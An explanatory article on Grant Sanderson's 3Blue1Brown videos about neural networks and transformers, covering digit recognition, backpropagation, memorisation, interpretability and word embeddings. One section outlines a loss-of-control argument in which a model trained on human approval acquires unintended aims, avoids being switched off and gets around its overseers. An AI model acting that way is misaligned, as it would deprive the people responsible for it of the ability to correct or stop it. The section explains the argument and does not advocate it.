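# 3Blue1Brown's neural network and transformer videos, and how little they say about AI risk

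## The videos, their author and what AI risk means here

3Blue1Brown is a YouTube channel on which Grant Sanderson explains mathematics with computer animation. One of its series is about neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Sanderson began it in 2017 with four videos about a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In 2024 he covered the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and in 2026 the formula used to score a language model's predictions during training. He explains in detail how these systems work but talks much less in the series about whether they are dangerous. How much less depends on what counts as a remark about danger.

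### Sanderson and his method

Sanderson studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford. He graduated in 2015, according to KI-Campus' *Neural Networks*, a page on a German learning platform for AI, and then spent about a year as a content fellow at Khan Academy, where he wrote articles and made videos about multivariable calculus while building his own channel. According to a profile by Dropbox, the file-storage company, he reasoned at the time that an explainer in this century needs an online presence and that academia is "not necessarily going to be the most stable place in the world."

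Sanderson, in *About*, dates his move to 3Blue1Brown as his main occupation to the end of 2016. Since then he has also contributed visuals to the documentary *A Trip to Infinity*, and Sanderson, in *About the Channel*, adds a semester of lecturing for an MIT course on computational thinking and some writing for the science magazine *Quanta*. None of these biographies mentions a job in AI research, and he is quick to tell people who write to him that he isn't a research mathematician either. He teaches other people's results. (The channel's odd name describes his right eye, which is roughly three quarters blue and one quarter brown.)

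The channel grew out of a programming project. Sanderson told the mathematics blog The Aperiodical, in *-e^iπ to Watch*, that he wanted to play around with writing his own animation library, made a video with it, and then kept improving the library and making more videos. The library, manim, is free and open-source, and he uses it for almost all of his animations. Users write Python code that describes the objects on the screen and how they move, manim turns the code into short clips, and ordinary editing software joins the clips. Sanderson recommends it for visuals that benefit from "precision, loops and abstraction". A neural network is a nearly ideal case because it has many identical parts with many connections between them, and a few lines of code can draw them all.

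He told The Aperiodical that his general approach is to "put the visuals first, and let the explanation form around that". He advises other people who want to make mathematics videos to give examples before general frameworks, never start with definitions, and always ask what picture might help, though he grants that some topics don't lend themselves to one. He also thinks that every movement on the screen should make the same point as the narration, and that the choice of topic matters far more than production quality.

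The first neural network lesson follows the advice. It opens with several images of the digit three, each in different handwriting, and the question of how you would write a program to recognise them all. The definition of a neural network comes later, after the viewer has seen that the usual programming tools don't seem adequate.

### What is in the series

The 2017 and 2024 dates come from *Neural Networks*, the list of lessons on 3Blue1Brown's website. The two 2026 additions are *Reinventing Entropy* (Sanderson, 2026), on how far language can be compressed, and *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (Sanderson, 2026), on how much less efficient compression is with a wrong model of the probabilities.

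| Date | Lesson | Video chapter | Website chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2017 | But what is a neural network? | 1 | 1 |
| 16 October 2017 | Gradient descent, how neural networks learn | 2 | 2 |
| 16 October 2017 | Analyzing our neural network (text only) | none | 3 |
| 3 November 2017 | What is backpropagation really doing? | 3 | 4 |
| 3 November 2017 | Backpropagation calculus | 4 | 5 |
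| 1 April 2024 | But what is a GPT? | 5 | 5 |
| 7 April 2024 | Visualizing attention, a transformer's heart | 6 | 6 |
| 31 August 2024 | How might LLMs store facts | 7 | 7 |
| 20 November 2024 | Large Language Models explained briefly | none | none |
| 7 June 2026 | Reinventing Entropy | none | none |
| 16 July 2026 | But what is Cross-Entropy? | none | none |

The website and YouTube number the chapters differently, and the YouTube numbers are less confusing. YouTube has four videos from 2017, but the website has five lessons because it includes a written interlude, 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, where readers draw digits and watch the numbers inside the trained network change as they draw. The interlude is chapter 3 on the website, so the two lessons on backpropagation (the method for working out how to adjust a network) are chapters 4 and 5 there. When Sanderson returned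 to the subject in 2024, he continued from the YouTube count. The website therefore has two chapter fives, *Backpropagation calculus* by Sanderson and Pullen (2017) and *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* by Sanderson and Sun (2024), which is the GPT video under a newer title.

Josh Pullen and Justin Sun, who are named as co-authors, adapted Sanderson's videos into text for the website. The written wording is therefore partly theirs and may differ from what he says aloud.

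The short introduction came out in November 2024, after the three transformer chapters, but it comes before them on the website. Sanderson made it for an exhibit at the Computer History Museum, according to its YouTube description, which is reproduced in the blog post *A video*. On the same day as the introduction, he published *Visualizing transformers and attention* (Sanderson, 2024), a recorded talk that covers the same material at a more technical level. He was still lecturing on the subject in February 2026, when he spoke to a full house about the high-dimensional geometry behind language models, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Against all odds, popular math animator Grant Sanderson wooed into the redwoods*.

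In the newsletter post *Reinventing Entropy*, Grant Sanderson recalls that in April he planned the 2026 lessons as one video on cross-entropy and why developers use it in training. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model's predicted probabilities fit what came next. Two months later the plan had grown to three videos on information theory and the slogan "compression is intelligence". He found this funny because cross-entropy takes up one fairly simple line in the code that trains a language model. The website files the first part under computer science and the second under neural networks.

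The third part doesn't seem to be out yet. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is cross-entropy?*, the newsletter post for the second part, calls the series a trilogy, but on the website the second part is followed by a guest video about AI images from another channel, Welch Labs. The video 3Blue1Brown features as new on its home page, dated 16 October 2026, is a separate piece on the future of mathematics as AI keeps improving.

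### Networks, parameters, training and language models

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and produces other numbers. The network in the first video takes in 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a small image, and produces ten, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit with the highest number is the network's answer. The network has layers of neurons between its input and output. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* describes a neuron as simply "a thing that holds a number". The program calculates the numbers in each layer from those in the layer before.

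How much each number counts in that calculation depends on the network's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Sanderson likes to compare parameters to knobs and dials. The digit network has 13,002 of them, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions. Programmers write the procedure that combines these numbers and decide how many layers the network has. They don't choose the values of the parameters, and without good values the procedure produces useless output.

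Training is the search for good parameter values, starting from random ones. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the output better. It repeats this many times with more examples. The loss, called the cost in the 2017 chapters, measures how wrong the outputs are, and the goal of training is to make it small. For the digit network, people had to label each image with the right answer.

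With a language model nobody has to label anything, because the text contains the answers. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, define a large language model as a mathematical function that predicts the next word for any piece of text. It doesn't settle on one word, though; it gives a probability to every possible next word. In training, the computer feeds in all but the last word of a passage and checks how much probability the model gave to the word that really stood there. ("Word" is a simplification. Language models work with tokens, which are often words but can also be parts of words.)

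Sanderson and Sun use a film script to explain how a program that predicts the next word can hold a conversation. In the script, a person asks an AI assistant a question, but someone has torn off the assistant's reply. A person with a good enough predictor could restore it. They would feed in the script so far, take a word from the prediction, add it to the script, and repeat the process with the longer script. A chatbot does the same, with the user's message written into the script as the human's lines.

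This first and largest stage of training, on existing text, is called pretraining. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers. Sanderson and Sun describe workers who flag unhelpful or problematic predictions, and their corrections change the parameters again to make the answers people prefer more likely.

### Alignment, risk and four different claims

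Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Language models have this problem as soon as pretraining ends. A model that has only learned to continue text may follow a question with three more questions, since many web pages look like that. Po (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a set of slides for engineering students in Hong Kong, that early models wrote impressive text but could not align with a particular user's goals without heavy retraining for each task.

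People use the word "alignment" for problems of very different seriousness. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* lists better formatting, a more concise style and a product that people could use every day among the gains from RLHF. Other alignment researchers have in mind a future system more capable than the people supervising it, where a failure would do much more harm than a clumsy answer.

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI, through misuse, accident, social effects or systems that escape human control. A neural network teacher could tell an audience several things relevant to AI risk, and four of them are easy to confuse.

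Engineers can print out every parameter of a large language model and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer and not another. Sanderson and Sun say that researchers design the framework, but the specific behaviour emerges from the tuning of hundreds of billions of parameters, which makes individual predictions very hard to explain. This opacity alone doesn't make a model dangerous. The digit network is also hard to interpret, but it is harmless. The 2017 lesson gives a practical reason not to treat a network as a "total black box", which is that a feel for the weights gives you somewhere to start when the network doesn't work as expected. Opacity becomes a safety problem when a system can do real damage and the people responsible need to know beforehand what it will do. They can test it, but only in the situations they think of.

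Another is that a model's behaviour has to be steered by further training. Any explanation of RLHF implies this, since the method would be pointless if pretraining already produced a good assistant, but it leaves open how well the steering works. A viewer could find the explanation reassuring, because it describes workers fixing a problem, or worrying, because the training rewards whatever raters approve of, and raters can approve of a false answer. Without some mention of how the method fails, the reassuring reading is probably more natural.

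Another risk is social harm, which AI can do while people remain in charge of it. Examples include fraud with machine-written messages, mass surveillance, lost jobs, and people following a chatbot's bad medical advice. None of this requires the system to have aims of its own. Better steering prevents some of it, such as the bad advice, but a model that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a fraudster.

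Loss of control is a different risk, in which an AI system acts against the people responsible for it and they may be unable to stop or correct it. People who argue that this could happen usually start from the fact that developers can't read a model's aims from its parameters, and that training on human approval rewards behaviour that looks good to the raters. A model could therefore come out of training with aims that nobody intended or noticed. Avoiding being switched off would then help the system achieve a wide range of aims. For the argument to hold, the system must also pursue its aims over long stretches and be capable enough to get around its overseers. A person can agree that language models are opaque and that RLHF is imperfect, and still reject one of these further steps. So a teacher who tells an audience that nobody can fully explain a model's predictions has not warned them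 that AI might escape control, even though people who do give that warning rely on the same fact.

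## How the 2017 chapters teach a network to read digits

Even the digit network in the 2017 chapters, which is small enough to train on a home computer, is opaque. Sanderson explains its structure in the first video and its training in the second. He then looks inside the trained network and finds that it doesn't work the way he had suggested it might. The last two chapters return to training and explain how the computer calculates each adjustment to the network.

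### From 784 pixels to ten numbers

The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28-pixel image. Each input is the pixel's brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two layers of 16 neurons each, called hidden layers, are between the inputs and the ten outputs. Sanderson admits in 3Blue1Brown's first lesson that the number and size of these layers are fairly arbitrary. He chose two layers to suit his explanation, and 16 neurons because that many fit nicely on the screen.

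The explanation starts from how people recognise digits. A 9 has a loop at the top and a line on the right, and an 8 has two loops. Each neuron in the second hidden layer might respond to one such part, and each neuron in the first hidden layer to one of the short edges that form it. The output layer would then only need to learn which parts belong to which digit. Sanderson hopes the network works this way and promises to check after training.

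Each neuron is connected to every neuron in the previous layer, and each connection has a weight. To calculate a neuron's number, the program multiplies each number in the previous layer by the weight of its connection, then adds up the results and a number called the bias. Sanderson draws the 784 weights of a neuron in the first hidden layer as a 28-by-28 picture. A neuron that detects a short horizontal edge would have positive weights along a narrow strip and negative weights just above and below it. Without the negative weights, a big bright blob would activate it too. The bias sets a threshold. With a bias of -10, the weighted sum has to exceed 10 before the neuron becomes meaningfully active.

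The parameter count follows from the sizes of the layers:

| Step | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 |
| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

Together that makes 13,002, and nearly all of them sit between the pixels and the first hidden layer.

The formula a' = σ(Wa + b) computes each layer from the one before it. The list a holds the numbers in one layer, and a' holds the numbers in the next. W is the grid of weights, with one row for each neuron in the next layer, and b is the list of biases. In the first step, W has 16 rows and 784 columns. The symbol σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)), which squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5, 5 into about 0.993 and -5 into about 0.007. The network applies the formula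 three times to get from pixels to digits. Without the sigmoid, or another function whose graph isn't a straight line, the three steps could be reduced to a single multiplication and addition, and the hidden layers would add nothing.

The sigmoid was already old-fashioned in 2017, when most newer networks used ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers alone. Sanderson discusses this with Lisha Li at the end of the first video. Li wrote her doctorate on the theory of deep learning and worked at Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm that helped fund the video. The written lesson attributes the change to the sigmoid's curve, which is almost flat for large positive and negative inputs. A small change to a weight hardly affects the output there, so training gets little guidance. ReLU keeps the same slope for all positive inputs, but it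 is completely flat for negative ones, which the lesson doesn't mention. In the video, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Understanding Neural Networks and Their Learning Process*, Li says only that networks with sigmoids were hard to train, people tried ReLU, and it happened to work very well in very deep networks.

### Training as a walk downhill

Sanderson scores the network with a squared-error cost. For an image of a 3, the output neuron for 3 should hold 1 and the other nine should hold 0. The program subtracts these targets from the actual outputs, squares the ten differences and adds them up. If all ten outputs are 0.5, the cost is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If the output for 3 is 0.9 and the others are 0.1, the cost is 0.1. The network's overall cost is the average over all training images. Language models use a different loss, cross-entropy. The images come from MNIST, a free collection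 of tens of thousands of labelled handwritten digits, and some are held back from training to test the network on digits it hasn't seen.

The network's cost depends on 13,002 numbers, but 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, the written version of the second lesson, starts with a cost that depends on only one. If the curve slopes upward at the current value, you move left, and if it slopes downward, you move right. Repeating this takes you into a valley, like a ball rolling downhill. Steps proportional to the slope get smaller near the bottom, which helps to avoid overshooting. The valley you reach depends on where you start, and there may be a deeper one elsewhere.

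The cost has one slope for each of the network's 13,002 parameters, and the list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇C. It points in the direction that increases the cost fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, changing the parameters by -η∇C, where η is the learning rate. A larger η means longer steps and more risk of jumping back and forth over the minimum. Nobody can picture a direction in 13,002 dimensions, so Sanderson suggests reading the gradient as a list of priorities. If the entry for one weight is 3.2 and the entry for another is 0.1, the cost is 32 times as sensitive to the first.

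Sanderson comments that once you see how machine learning works, it feels "a lot less like some crazy sci-fi premise" and more like a calculus exercise. This is a fair description of the procedure, but you can't tell from it what the procedure will produce. Later in the same video, the result turns out not to be what he had hoped for.

Backpropagation is the method for calculating the gradient. 3Blue1Brown's *What is backpropagation really doing?* explains it first without formulas, using a single image of a 2. The output for 2 should go up and the other nine should go down, each in proportion to its error. There are three ways to raise an output: increase its bias, change its weights, or change the numbers in the previous layer. Weights on connections from bright neurons matter most because the program multiplies them by larger numbers. Training can't set the previous layer's numbers directly,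 but it can add up the changes to them that would help each of the ten outputs, then apply the same reasoning one layer further back.

Training on this image alone would produce a network that calls everything a 2, so the computer averages the adjustments over many images. Using every image for every step would take too long, so the computer shuffles the images into small batches of, say, 100 and takes a step after each batch. Sanderson compares the result to a drunk man stumbling quickly downhill, rather than a careful man who calculates each step.

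### One weight, with numbers

For the calculus, Sanderson and Pullen shrink the network to one neuron per layer and derive the formulas. They don't put numbers in, but it's easy to do. Suppose the second-to-last neuron holds 0.8, the last weight w is 1.5, the last bias is -1, and the output should be 1. Then:

- The weighted sum is z = 1.5 × 0.8 - 1 = 0.2.
- The output is σ(0.2) ≈ 0.5498.
- The cost is (0.5498 - 1)² ≈ 0.203.

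A change in w changes z, which changes the output, which changes the cost. The chain rule of calculus says to multiply the three rates of change:

- z changes 0.8 times as fast as w, because 0.8 is the number that w multiplies.
- The output changes 0.2475 times as fast as z. This is the slope of the sigmoid at 0.2, which equals 0.5498 × (1 - 0.5498).
- The cost changes 2 × (0.5498 - 1) = -0.9004 times as fast as the output.

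The product is about -0.178. Raising w by 0.01 should therefore lower the cost by about 0.0018, and it does. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 moves w from 1.5 to about 1.678, which reduces the cost from 0.203 to 0.172 if nothing else changes.

For the bias, the first factor is 1 instead of 0.8, so the answer is -0.223. For a weight one layer earlier, the computer first finds how sensitive the cost is to the second-to-last neuron. The first factor is now w, which gives 1.5 × -0.223 ≈ -0.334. If the neuron before that holds 0.5, the computer then multiplies by 0.16 (the slope of the sigmoid where its output is 0.8) and by 0.5 to get about -0.027, less than a sixth of the figure for the last weight. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so each additional layer tends to shrink the numbers, which is one reason deep networks with sigmoids were slow to train.

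In a network with several neurons per layer, an early neuron affects the cost along several paths, and the computer adds up the contributions. Otherwise the calculation is the same.

### What Sanderson found inside the trained network

The trained network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, and some of the digits it gets wrong are hard for people too. Sanderson says a few changes to the hidden layers can raise this to 98%. 3Blue1Brown's written lesson on analysing the network adds that modern networks reach 99.75%, and Sanderson isn't sure most humans could beat that.

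He then returns to whether the layers pick out edges and loops, as he had hoped. "Well, for this one at least, not at all," he says in the second video, according to the transcript in Curatube's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*. He draws the weights of the first hidden layer as pictures, and they look almost random, with some loose patterns in the middle. The network has settled into a "happy little local minimum" where it gets most digits right by some other method.

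Sanderson also feeds the network an image of random noise. A sensible system would give ten low outputs, or ten similar ones, but the network classifies the noise as a 5, as confidently as it does a real 5. He attributes this to the training. Every training image showed a centred digit, and the cost function always favoured an output of 1 for one digit and 0 for the rest, so the network was never trained to recognise that an image contains no digit.

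Another weakness, according to the written lesson, is that the training makes no use of which pixels are next to each other. If you scrambled the 784 pixels in the same way for every image, this kind of network would learn just as well, although no person could read the digits. So it isn't so surprising that its weights don't look like edges.

These results illustrate the earlier point about opacity. Sanderson could see every parameter and had a specific, plausible idea of how the network might work, but the idea was wrong. The 96% accuracy didn't reveal that. It also didn't show how the network would respond to noise, since the test images were all digits. Sanderson can explain why the network's answer to the noise is confident, but he doesn't explain why it is a 5. Following the arithmetic through the network would produce the same answer but probably wouldn't explain it.

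His network doesn't seem to be a fluke. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) observes that fully connected networks, the type Sanderson uses, don't appear to be interpretable on this task. But it also contains some evidence that weights can be made readable without losing accuracy, at least in a tiny network. The researchers trained two even simpler digit networks, with no hidden layers, which differed only in the loss. Their accuracy on new images was practically identical, at 92.50% and 92.49%. With the usual cross-entropy loss the weights were hard to read, whereas with the new loss they resembled pictures of the digits, and most weights near the border of the image were almost exactly zero.

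### Networks that memorise shuffled labels

A network that doesn't look for edges and loops may simply have memorised its training images. The second video ends with another part of the interview with Li, about research on this question. (The written lessons omit this part.) Sanderson introduces the first paper himself. In it, researchers shuffled the labels of a training set so that they had nothing to do with the images, and a large image network still learned to reproduce all the shuffled labels.

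That is a fair summary of what Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained one network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. With random labels, it learned to match the label of every training image but got 9.78% of new images right, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training but got more than 85% of new images right. A larger network, trained on a million photos with random labels from a thousand categories, reached 95.20% in training.

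The result troubled theorists because a standard explanation of why networks do well on new data was that they lack the capacity to memorise. These networks clearly could memorise, yet when trained on true labels they learned something that carried over to new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle.

Li then describes a second paper, which she says was not exactly a rebuttal. She says accuracy improves very slowly, almost in a straight line, when the labels are random, but improves fast with real labels after a little fiddling at the start. The contrast is real, but she probably overstates it. Zhang and colleagues found that random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, and that the network fit them quickly once it began to fit them at all.

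The second paper, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), has better evidence than training speed. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a network 100 times from different random starting points, with a single pass through the data each time. The network classified some real images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run, but when it was trained on noise, the images differed much less. This makes sense if the network picks up patterns that many real images share, because some images will fit those patterns better than others, while a network that memorises has to deal with each image separately. In another experiment, they trained a network with two layers of 16 units, almost the same as Sanderson's design, on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits. Only a few of the real digits strongly influenced training, whereas nearly all the examples did when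 the data was random. They conclude that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation for Sanderson's network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, that is 120,784 parameters, more than nine times as many as Sanderson's network has. A smaller network might still memorise the training images, since the proof only shows how many parameters are enough. But memorised answers wouldn't help with new images, and the network gets 96% of those right, so it must have learned patterns of some kind, though not ones a person would have thought of.

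### The edges that turned up elsewhere

Sanderson presents the digit network as a starting point, "old technology" from the 1980s and 1990s. In the second video, 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* (2017), he recommends Michael Nielsen's free online book, which has the code for this example. He also recommends Chris Olah's blog and the articles in Distill, an online journal about machine learning, because the material is beautiful. The video's description links to all three and adds the Welch Labs videos and a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The description doesn't mention safety, but a viewer who followed the links to Olah and Distill would have come across some of the main early work on interpretability.

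On 7 November 2017, four days after the last of the 2017 chapters, Distill published an article on what the neurons in an image network respond to. Google Research's blog post announcing it, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a network called GoogLeNet that detects edges in its early layers, uses them to detect textures, and then detects patterns and parts of objects. This is very close to what Sanderson had hoped to find in his digit network.

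GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, is much larger than the digit network and learned from photographs. It is also convolutional, which means it applies the same small grid of weights all over the image, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere. Any of these differences could help explain why edge detectors appeared in GoogLeNet but not in the digit network.

Olah and others, by then at OpenAI, went on to study the connections between the neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that the weights contain meaningful algorithms which people can find. Its best example is a family of neurons that detect curves. According to *Curve Detectors*, each of these neurons, whatever the colour or brightness of the curve, responds most at one angle and gradually less as the curve turns away from it, and together they cover every angle. The network learned these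 detectors although its training only rewarded correct labels for whole images. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah reports finding curve detectors in every vision model the team had examined.

These successes cover parts of a network, and many other neurons have no single clear meaning, partly because of superposition, which comes up in the 2024 chapters. The researchers got further with curves. In the first 2017 video, Sanderson imagined setting all of a network's weights by hand so that its layers would pick up edges and then larger patterns, an idea he called "at once fun and kind of horrifying". Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did a version of this in *Curve Circuits*. They worked out from InceptionV1's weights how it builds curves out of lines and edges, then made a small network by hand that uses the same method. Its neurons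 responded to test curves in roughly the same way as the trained ones.

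## How the series turns text into vectors and back into a prediction

The networks in the 2017 chapters work on images, which a computer already stores as numbers. A language model has to turn text into numbers first and turn numbers back into text at the end. Chapter 5, the first of the 2024 chapters, is mostly about these two conversions. Sanderson takes his figures from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Bigger and better models existed when he made the video, but he says companies tend to be more secretive about the figures for those models.

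### Predict, sample, repeat

GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer". Like the predictor in the film script, it generates text one token at a time. The program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 60% gets picked about six times out of ten.

In the video version of Sanderson and Sun's lesson, Sanderson says "it really doesn't feel like this should actually work". He tries it with GPT-2, an older model, on his laptop and gets a story that makes little sense. Then he switches to GPT-3, which he calls the same basic model but much bigger, and gets a sensible one. His description is nearly exact, since *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists only one change to GPT-2's design, a sparser pattern of attention in some layers. Two stories are weak evidence that size made the difference,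 but the paper has better evidence. The researchers trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the loss fell smoothly as they used more computing power.

The random choice is also why a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Sanderson and Sun point out in their short introduction that the model itself is deterministic, so the same passage always produces the same probabilities.

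### From text to vectors

Chapter 5 mostly treats tokens as if they were words, but it does show a real example in which "cleverest" becomes "cle", "ve" and "rest", pieces that have nothing to do with the word's meaning. GPT-3's vocabulary consists of groups of characters that often occur together in text, so common words usually get their own token and rarer ones get split. In the explainer *HOW DEEP IS THE MACHINE?*, "Not all heroes wear capes" becomes six tokens because "capes" splits into "cap" and "es", and the model receives them as the numbers 3673, 477, 10281, 5806, 1451 and 274.

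A model with a fixed list of whole words couldn't handle a misspelling or a new name, although whole words would be easier to follow. The list would also be long. A talk summary from AI Engineer, a conference for developers, compares roughly 170,000 English words with GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, and other languages would add more words.

The numbers 3673 and 477 are only labels, so the model next replaces each one with a vector, the token's column in the embedding matrix. The matrix has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a column is equivalent to multiplying the matrix by a list of 50,257 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in the token's position, so this step fits Sanderson's general rule that nearly everything in a transformer is matrix multiplication.

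GPT-3's matrix has 12,288 rows and 50,257 columns, for a total of 617,558,016 parameters. Vector length varies between models, and Meta's Llama 3 uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to Quanta Magazine.

The column for "king" is the same whether the passage is about chess or Shakespeare. Sanderson says the vectors also encode each token's position, though he puts off explaining that. The attention and MLP blocks have to add everything else about the context. In his example, the passage describes a king who lived in Scotland and murdered the previous king, and the vector moves step by step from plain "king" towards something like Macbeth. GPT-3 can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, so the data going through it is a grid of 2,048 columns with 12,288 numbers each. Anything earlier in a long conversation is lost, and Sanderson says this is why early versions of ChatGPT seemed to lose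 track of what had been said.

### Directions with meaning

Sanderson's main idea about embeddings is that training tends to produce a space in which directions have meaning. He searches for the words closest to "tower" and gets other tower-like words. He then shows that subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "woman" gives a result similar to subtracting "king" from "queen". If you didn't know the word for a female monarch, you could look for it by calculating king − man + woman and finding the nearest word.

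The other examples work the same way. Hitler − Germany + Italy is very close to Mussolini. Sanderson's favourite example may be sushi − Japan + Germany, which in some models is very close to bratwurst.

He also uses the dot product to test whether cats − cat is a general direction for plurals. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It is positive if the vectors point in similar directions, zero if they are perpendicular, and negative if they point in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "cat" at (2, 1) and "cats" at (2, 3). Then cats − cat is (0, 2). Its dot product with "dog" at (3, 1) is 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2, and with "dogs" at (3, 3) it is 6. With real embeddings, Sanderson finds that plural nouns consistently score higher than singular ones. The scores for "one", "two", "three" and "four" also rise in order.

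The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their alignment, so a search for the nearest word usually compares only the angles between vectors.

### The picture in three dimensions

No animation can show 12,288 dimensions, so Sanderson chooses a three-dimensional slice and projects the words onto it. Parallel arrows still look parallel in the projection, but other arrows can look parallel too, and two words that touch on the screen may be far apart in the dimensions you can't see. So the picture illustrates the relationships, but the evidence for them has to come from calculations like the ones with the dot product.

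The slice could also wrongly suggest that each axis stands for something. In a trained model, a single number in the list usually has no meaning you could name. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick compares the basic idea of an embedding to a game of 20 Questions, with features such as animal or vegetable, but nobody chooses the questions for a trained model. Sanderson avoids tying meanings to single axes by talking about directions, which can run diagonally across all the axes.

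Sanderson taught the same geometry in his February 2026 talk at UC Santa Cruz. According to the university, he explained that the distance and angle between two word vectors reflect how closely related the words are. He called it "really fruitful" to think of these long lists of numbers as points in a space. The university's article says he "lifted the veil on the black box", which seems too strong, because the geometry alone doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

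Language models were also more of a motivation than the main subject. 3Blue1Brown's newsletter post about the talk, *The most underappreciated formula*, says it centres on deriving the volumes of spheres in higher dimensions. Sanderson had given the talk in Madison four days earlier, and The Daily Cardinal's *‘Mathematicians are just going crazy’* (2026) describes the opening puzzle, which is to find the probability that the squares of two random numbers between −1 and 1 add up to less than 1. The two numbers are the coordinates of a random point in a square, and their squares add up to less than 1 when the point lies inside the circle that just fits in the square. The probability is the circle's share of the square's area, π/4 or about 78.5%.

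In three dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills about 52.4% of it. The volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions is π^(n/2)/(n/2)!, and the factorial eventually grows much faster than the power of π. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only 0.25% of the cube. In 100 dimensions, the ball's volume is about 2 × 10^-40. Almost all of a high-dimensional cube is outside the ball, towards the corners, which is hard to guess from the box of floating words in chapter 5.

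Bay Area Science's listing for an earlier version of the talk says that many such facts are directly relevant to machine learning and to how much models improve with scale alone. One reason is that high-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, a fact Sanderson uses in chapter 7.

### How well the arithmetic works

Sanderson says the king and queen example "kind of" works. In the model he was using, the real vector for "queen" is a little farther away than the arithmetic suggests. He suspects this is because people don't use "queen" merely as a feminine version of "king", and he finds that family relations are much better examples.

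Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) made this kind of arithmetic famous in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, but he doesn't mention that they excluded the words in the question from the search for the nearest word. Without that exclusion, Linzen (2016) observed in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word is usually one of the three you started with, most often the one you added the difference to, so king − man + woman tends to give "king". *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the problem to the differences between word vectors, which vary too much from one pair of words to the next to support the arithmetic.

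Leaving out the starting words can make the result look better than it is. If "queen" happens to be the closest other word to "king", you'll get "queen" even if woman − man contributes nothing. It can also make a model look more prejudiced than it is. Researchers have used the same arithmetic to look for prejudice in embeddings, and found results such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". But a program that leaves out the starting words can't answer "doctor" when asked to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, agree that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that analogies are probably the wrong tool for finding them and have exaggerated some.

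The errors are easy to see in the examples that Mikolov and colleagues published. Their table pairs Japan with sushi and Germany with bratwurst, but the same relationship gives tapas for France. The relationship between copper and its symbol, Cu, correctly gives Au for gold but gives plutonium for uranium. By their strict measure, the examples in the table would score only about 60%.

*Analogies Explained* (2019) nevertheless derives the arithmetic from how often words occur together, so it isn't just a trick of the search. In this account, king − man + woman would land exactly on "queen" if "man" and "queen" together could stand in for "king" and "woman" together, and if the words within each pair were statistically independent. Neither condition is quite met, and the resulting errors add up to the gap between the result and "queen". In the paper's example, the total error is smallest for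 "queen".

There is also evidence that people recognise the pattern as a good analogy. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models' answers to 846 word analogies with people's answers. On average, human raters preferred the answers from five of the models to those from people, a preference partly explained by how closely the answers fit the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues still call the arithmetic's success at solving analogies "somewhat fragile".

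All of these results, and Sanderson's animations, use word vectors from before transformers or from simpler models of the same kind. Sanderson says in the video that his model is "not a transformer" but is enough to illustrate the idea. The written lesson mentions a "simple word-to-vector model" but omits the warning, so a reader could easily assume that the examples come from GPT-3.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether the arithmetic works inside the language model Llama-2-7b. They fed in each word after a short phrase such as "She travelled to", took the word's vector from one of the model's layers, and checked whether Athens − Greece + China was closest to Beijing. The test was fairly easy because they compared the result only with the words in that task. Accuracy was 47% with the model's original vectors and 80% when they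 first transformed the vectors using weights from the parts of the model that copy word meanings.

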